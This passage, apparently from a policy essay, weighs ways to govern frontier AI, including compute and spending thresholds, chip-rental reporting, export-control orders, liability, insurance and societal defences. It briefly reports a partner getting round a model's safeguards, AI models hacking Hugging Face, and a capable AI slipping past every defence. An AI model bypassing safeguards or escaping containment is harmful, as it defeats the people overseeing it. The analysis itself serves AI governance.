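Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have discussed using pretraining loss instead of compute. This loss is a model's error in predicting text, which OpenAI published for its models, and it tracks capability better than compute does when algorithms improve. Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on common limits, based partly on loss, and not pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan supports sharing such measures but thinks loss has drawbacks as a limit. It leaves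 out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems. It also depends on developers sharing results honestly, so it wouldn't help with a laboratory that regulators don't know about.

### Following the money and the chips

Ball would regulate companies instead of individual models. A company's duties could then cover all its models, including those it keeps for itself, and wouldn't depend on how it divides compute between training and use. This approach fits the private laboratory well, but Ball's own scheme is voluntary. Developers that submit to private oversight would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse, so a laboratory without customers would gain almost nothing by joining.

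A compulsory test based on yearly spending would suit this case better than one based on revenue. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. A threshold of $100 million a year would therefore cover the leading developers, as well as a billionaire who paid $210 million for a training run, while leaving out most small companies.

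Spending thresholds also become outdated as training gets cheaper. If costs fell sixfold a year, a $210 million run would fall below a $100 million threshold after about five months. A threshold that also counted spending on experiments, staff and running models would last longer. It would have to combine one person's spending across all their companies, or the owner could avoid it by splitting the spending between them.

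Cloud firms could make such a test enforceable by reporting large customers to a regulator. A rule could require them to report any owner who used 10,000 chips for a month. That is about 10²⁵ operations and costs about $22 million, so few university projects would reach it. To detect a run split between 12 firms, the regulator would also need records of smaller rentals, perhaps from 1,000 chips upwards, and would have to add them up by ultimate owner. Sellers of large numbers of chips would need to report too. Together, these reports seem the most promising way to find a billionaire's frontier laboratory, though they would do little about a small open-weight model on a few private servers.

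Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, 64% of compute goes to research on new capabilities and 19% to serving customers. Such disclosures would help a regulator that had already found a private laboratory, because chip purchases alone don't show whether someone is training a model, running agents or predicting the weather.

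Reporting reduces privacy, because a list of who rents chips could reveal a company's unannounced product or help a government harass its opponents. Regulators could reduce this risk by collecting only the owner's identity, the number of chips and the dates, and by requiring a court order for anything about the data or code. Scientists who model the climate or search for drugs use the same chips, so officials would need a quick way to clear legitimate projects.

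Strict rules could also concentrate control of AI. Kryś and colleagues argue that decentralised training may counter a dangerous concentration of power, and that it could let people contribute private data without handing it over. If regulators made independent training too expensive, they might stop an unknown billionaire but strengthen the few people who already control the leading companies.

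## Licences, liability and limits on owners and funders

Finding a billionaire's private laboratory helps only if someone has the power to restrain its owner. A government may be able to block a model before release, and a court can order the owner to pay for damage afterwards. Colleagues, funders and insurers can also refuse to take part. Most of these tools work best on companies that have customers and want to stay in business, and are weaker against someone spending their own money with nothing to sell.

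### A voluntary framework and a compulsory letter

In June 2026 the US government tried both voluntary and compulsory controls on frontier models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June told several agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer first asks whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners with officials.

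The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence. An article on the legal site Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one anyway without a statute.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used an existing power to order Anthropic, by letter, to suspend access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models from all its customers (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

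The legal basis was probably export control law. American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, and the department can send a single company a letter requiring it to get a licence. Rozenshtein says the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He finds the legal theory plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the weights never leave the developer's servers. An essay in the Harvard Law Review also finds that the export rules fit only by stretching them.

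The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. (The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.) Anthropic said the method had exposed only a few minor weaknesses, which the government already knew about and other public models shared.

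The government soon relented. Tech Policy Press reports that the commerce secretary first let named organisations use Mythos without a licence, and on 1 July Anthropic restored general access to Fable. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release.

On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration reportedly cleared a wider launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing that is "voluntary" in name only.

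The White House finalised its framework for testing AI models in August but has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) notes that it is therefore unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In November the administration declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. That month PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which is supposed to be independent, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

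Conner's description seems right for the leading companies. A developer that saw Anthropic lose its best products for 19 days has a strong reason to agree to a request. But the secrecy makes it very hard to tell whether officials apply the same standard to everyone, and they could use quiet delays to favour an owner they like.

### Why a hidden laboratory is harder to stop

The June letter shows that the US government can take a frontier model away from its users within hours if a known company runs it. Anthropic, which had staff, customers and an upcoming share offering to protect, obeyed. It apparently didn't challenge the letter in court, so nobody knows whether an owner who did would have won.

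The letter doesn't show that a government could stop someone it doesn't know about. The voluntary framework covers planned releases, so it wouldn't apply to a billionaire who trains a model only for private use. Its tests cover hacking, so a model that was dangerous in biology might not qualify even if the owner volunteered it. An export order could bar a laboratory's foreign employees from working with the model, but officials would first have to know where to send the order. If the laboratory employed only Americans and had no foreign users, it might not be exporting anything.

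An order to a developer also does little once a model's weights are public, because nobody can recall them. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

A licensing requirement for publishing weights might not survive in American courts either. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections in case they do. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight AI.

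Some members of Congress want to give the government clearer powers over AI companies. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A draft Senate bill would let the government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In mid-September, Everett and Gold saw almost no chance that Congress would act before the November elections (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026).

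Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment finds its risks unacceptable, provided there are protections against favouritism. The Center for American Progress wants any restriction to be temporary and open to court review. A power with these limits would be much safer than an unexplained letter. It would still work mainly on companies that officials can find, and a shutdown switch does little good if only the owner can reach it and refuses to use it.

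### When the damage exceeds the defendant's wealth

Liability makes people pay for the damage they cause. Victims enforce it by suing, usually after the harm, but the prospect of a large bill can make people more careful beforehand. A court can't collect more than the defendant has, so liability may not deter someone with few assets, whom economists call "judgment-proof".

Suppose an AI project has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage, and precautions costing $100 million would cut that chance to 0.2%. The precautions reduce the expected damage by $400 million (0.8% of $50 billion), so they are well worth buying. But the owner cares about how much a court could take.

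| Assets a court can reach | Expected payment the precautions save | Would a self-interested owner spend $100 million? |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $160,000 | No |
| $1 billion | $8 million | No |
| $10 billion | $80 million | No |
| $50 billion or more | $400 million | Yes |

In this example, the owner breaks even with a fortune of about $12.5 billion. By Forbes's figures, roughly 250 people have at least that much, so liability would deter them but not the other 90% or so of billionaires, whereas fixed fines deter the richest least.

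A shell company removes this advantage. Shareholders normally aren't liable for a company's debts, and courts rarely make exceptions. Someone with $50 billion could put $230 million into a new company and have it spend $210 million on training a model. If the model then causes the damage, the company has $20 million left to pay the victims, which covers 0.04% of their losses. The owner loses the $230 million and keeps the rest of the fortune.

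A legislature could make whoever controls a company personally liable for the largest harms it causes. The law would have to define control broadly, or owners would avoid liability by putting their shares in a trust or a relative's name. Victims would still have to prove which model caused the damage and find assets in a country whose courts would help them collect.

Personal liability is less effective against someone who badly underestimates the risk, the kind of person the unilateralist's curse is about. Even an owner rich enough to cover $50 billion in damage won't spend $100 million on precautions if he thinks the chance of disaster is only 0.01%, because he expects to pay just $5 million on average.

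### Making an insurer judge the risk

Compulsory insurance could deal with both the shell company and the overconfident owner. The law would require cover before a project starts, as the United States already does for rocket launches, so victims could be compensated even if the company had no money. The insurer would also make its own estimate of the risk. If it agreed that the chance of disaster was 1%, it would charge at least $500 million for full cover, but it could charge about $100 million if the owner took the precautions. Even an owner who thought the risk was imaginary would then save money by taking them.

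Owners will tend to choose the cheapest insurer, which may be the one that most underestimates the risk. This is the winner's curse again, but insurers have good reason to allow for it because they would lose their own money by underestimating the risk.

A bigger problem is that few insurers could pay $50 billion. One possible solution is to pool liability, as American nuclear operators do. Each nuclear site carries about $500 million of private insurance, and the operators are jointly responsible for roughly another $16 billion after a serious accident. The leading AI companies could set up a similar pool. A secret laboratory wouldn't join voluntarily, so its cloud provider or chip seller might have to ask for proof of insurance.

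### Who can refuse inside a project

The least burdensome check is a rule that two people must approve any dangerous step. In the earlier model of the unilateralist's curse, one person goes ahead with a project whose true value is −1 about 16% of the time. Requiring two people with independent errors to agree lowers that to about 2.5%. If half the variance in their errors is shared, it is about 6%, so a second approver who thinks like the owner is much less useful. The rule also blocks more good projects. Two people would block a project with a value of +1 about 29% of the time, compared with 16% for one person.

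An independent board can provide the same kind of check, but a company's sole owner can usually replace its directors and dismiss the second approver. These checks restrain an owner only if the owner has given up the power to remove them, for instance by transferring voting rights to independent trustees. A very rich person worried about their own judgement could do this before starting, as a practical way to follow the principle of conformity.

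Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest how outsiders could tell whether such a check is real. A company should name who answers for each important decision, say when the arrangement took effect, and publish a number that others can measure. They think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge. The company should record each challenge before it acts, because a record added afterwards can't show that anyone was able to change the decision. Later reviewers should ask whether the decision was reasonable given the evidence, since punishing every bad outcome encourages people to avoid difficult cases.

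They ask companies only to publish this information at first, and leave contracts and laws that would let an outsider stop a project until later. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed to do the same. This access would help evaluators find problems, but Rosenbacke and colleagues note that outsiders still can't stop anything at most laboratories.

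Employees can trigger an outside check, before or after any harm, by reporting what they see. Protection from dismissal makes reporting easier, and so would financial rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. If similar measures raised each employee's independent chance of exposing a harmful project from 2% to 10%, the chance of a project with ten employees staying secret would fall from about 82% to 35%. These measures wouldn't help if the owner had replaced all the employees with AI agents.

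### Conditions on money

A funder can hold back part of a grant until an outside tester approves the work, and can require two-person approval or whistleblower protection in the contract. The funder can enforce these conditions before any harm occurs by stopping payment. This stops working once the last payment has gone out, or if someone else offers to replace the money.

Grant conditions also can't restrain a funder who wants the dangerous project to go ahead. Such a person could choose a recipient in a country with weak rules and ask for no reports. The recipient's government could still act, but it may welcome the investment, in which case any restraint would have to come from the country where the funder lives.

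American private foundations already have to monitor how the money is spent by many of their foreign recipients, but this requirement is meant to prevent misuse of charitable funds and does little to address safety. Individuals who give away or invest their own money generally have no such duty. Export law may be a better starting point, because it bars US citizens anywhere in the world from supporting certain foreign weapons programmes without a licence. A similar rule could require anyone who pays for a very large AI training run abroad to report it to their home government. It would be hard to enforce against someone willing to move or to hide their involvement behind several companies, but it would at least give funders some legal responsibility.

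### Certification in exchange for protection

Ball proposes a voluntary scheme in which private governance bodies would check that AI developers meet a heightened standard of care. Only developers that met it would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse. The government would authorise and supervise several competing bodies, which Ball thinks could adapt faster than a single regulator. The proposal includes safeguards against bodies lowering their standards to win clients.

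The value of the protection depends on how much the developer has to lose. If there is a 1% chance of a $50 billion judgment over a customer's misuse, protection is worth about $500 million to a company with at least $50 billion, but only $200,000 to a company with $20 million. The scheme would therefore attract large companies much more than shell companies. It also relies less on the threat of lawsuits to deter harm and more on a check beforehand, so victims could end up worse off if the check is poor.

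Ball argues that a system for controlling everybody is unlikely for now, because capabilities spread too quickly to small developers, whose work the state can't easily see. He aims instead for "a modicum of order" among the frontier companies. That is a reasonable goal, but someone else has to deal with the private laboratory.

### Investigations and the suit to stop frontier development

A public investigation can force a company to reveal what it knows. The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The commission polices unfair or deceptive business practices, so it would have much less to investigate at a laboratory with no customers. Investigations also tend to follow complaints or incidents, although they may prevent later ones.

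Criminal law reaches individuals more directly. The June executive order told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This applies to someone using an open-weight model at home as much as to a company, provided the police can identify them.

On 12 November 2026, non-profits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that the non-profits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. If the court agreed, it would act before the harm occurred, which is unusual for a lawsuit.

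The suit faces serious obstacles. Private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law generally have to show that they have already lost money or property, which is difficult when the main danger lies in the future. Even a complete victory would bind only the defendants. A billionaire who wasn't sued could keep training and might hire some of the defendants' staff.

### Preparing for what nobody prevents

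All these tools try to stop people from building, releasing or misusing AI. Bernardi and colleagues argue that this becomes less practical as costs fall, because officials would have to supervise smaller and smaller developers. Controls also block good uses. For example, limiting a model's knowledge of viruses makes it less helpful to terrorists, but also to students and medical researchers. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want societies to adapt, which means reducing the harm a capability does once people have it.

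They describe three kinds of adaptation, using the example of criminals who send convincing AI-written emails to trick a weapons company's staff into giving up their passwords. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by keeping staff contact details private. It can make the attack less likely to succeed by training staff and limiting who can open sensitive files. And it can reduce the damage from a successful attack by keeping some false documents on its servers, so that a foreign buyer can't trust what the criminals stole.

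Defences like these have a major advantage against a hidden actor, because the defender doesn't need to know who the attacker is or how they got their model. They are also becoming urgent because, according to a forecast in Lawfare, open-weight models will soon be capable of the sort of hacking that OpenAI's models carried out against Hugging Face.

The main objection is that societies can't absorb some harms. If defences stop 95% of attempts and 100 people try, the chance of stopping all 100 is about 0.6%. That may be tolerable if each successful attempt causes a day without electricity, but not if it causes an engineered pandemic. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 100, the defences would have to stop about 99.9% of attempts. Defences might also fail completely against an AI system far more capable than the people trying to contain it, because it could find a way round each one.

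This is a good reason to keep controls on the most dangerous capabilities, even though those controls will weaken. Delaying the spread of a capability by two or three years is much more valuable if governments use the time to stock vaccines and repair old software. Bernardi and colleagues also see adaptation as adding to controls. For damage that people can repair, defences probably deserve more of the money, since they will still work when there are too many capable actors to watch.

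### Which tools reach which people

The table compares a billionaire who pays to train a model privately, the owner of a leading AI company, someone running an open-weight model, and a funder who works through another country. It also includes reports of large chip purchases for comparison. The entries are rough judgements, made on the assumption that the government wants to use its powers.

| Tool | When it acts | Self-funded trainer | Laboratory's owner | User of open weights | Funder abroad |
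|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before release and export orders | Mostly before harm | Weak if the model stays private | Strong | Almost none after the download | Depends on the other country |
| Liability | After harm, with some deterrence before | Strong only if the owner is personally liable | Fairly strong | Weak, since most users have too little to pay | Weak, because the link is hard to prove |
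| Compulsory insurance | Before | Strong if a supplier checks for it | Strong, up to what insurers can pay | Impractical | Depends on the other country |
| Boards and two-person approval | Before | Only if the owner can't remove them | Moderate | None | Restrain the recipient if the funder insists |
| Whistleblower protection | Before or after | Moderate, but weaker with fewer staff | Moderate | Almost none | Weak outside the funder's country |
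| Private certification | Before | Little reason to join | Moderate | None | Little reason to ask for it |
| Investigations and lawsuits | Mostly after | Weak until someone finds the laboratory | Strong but slow | Moderate if police can trace a crime | Weak |
| Reports of large chip purchases | Before | Potentially strong | Strong | Weak | Strong only if the supplier must report |
| Societal defences | Before and after | Useful against harm that people can repair | Useful, but less so against an owner's political power | The main protection | Useful against harm that people can repair |
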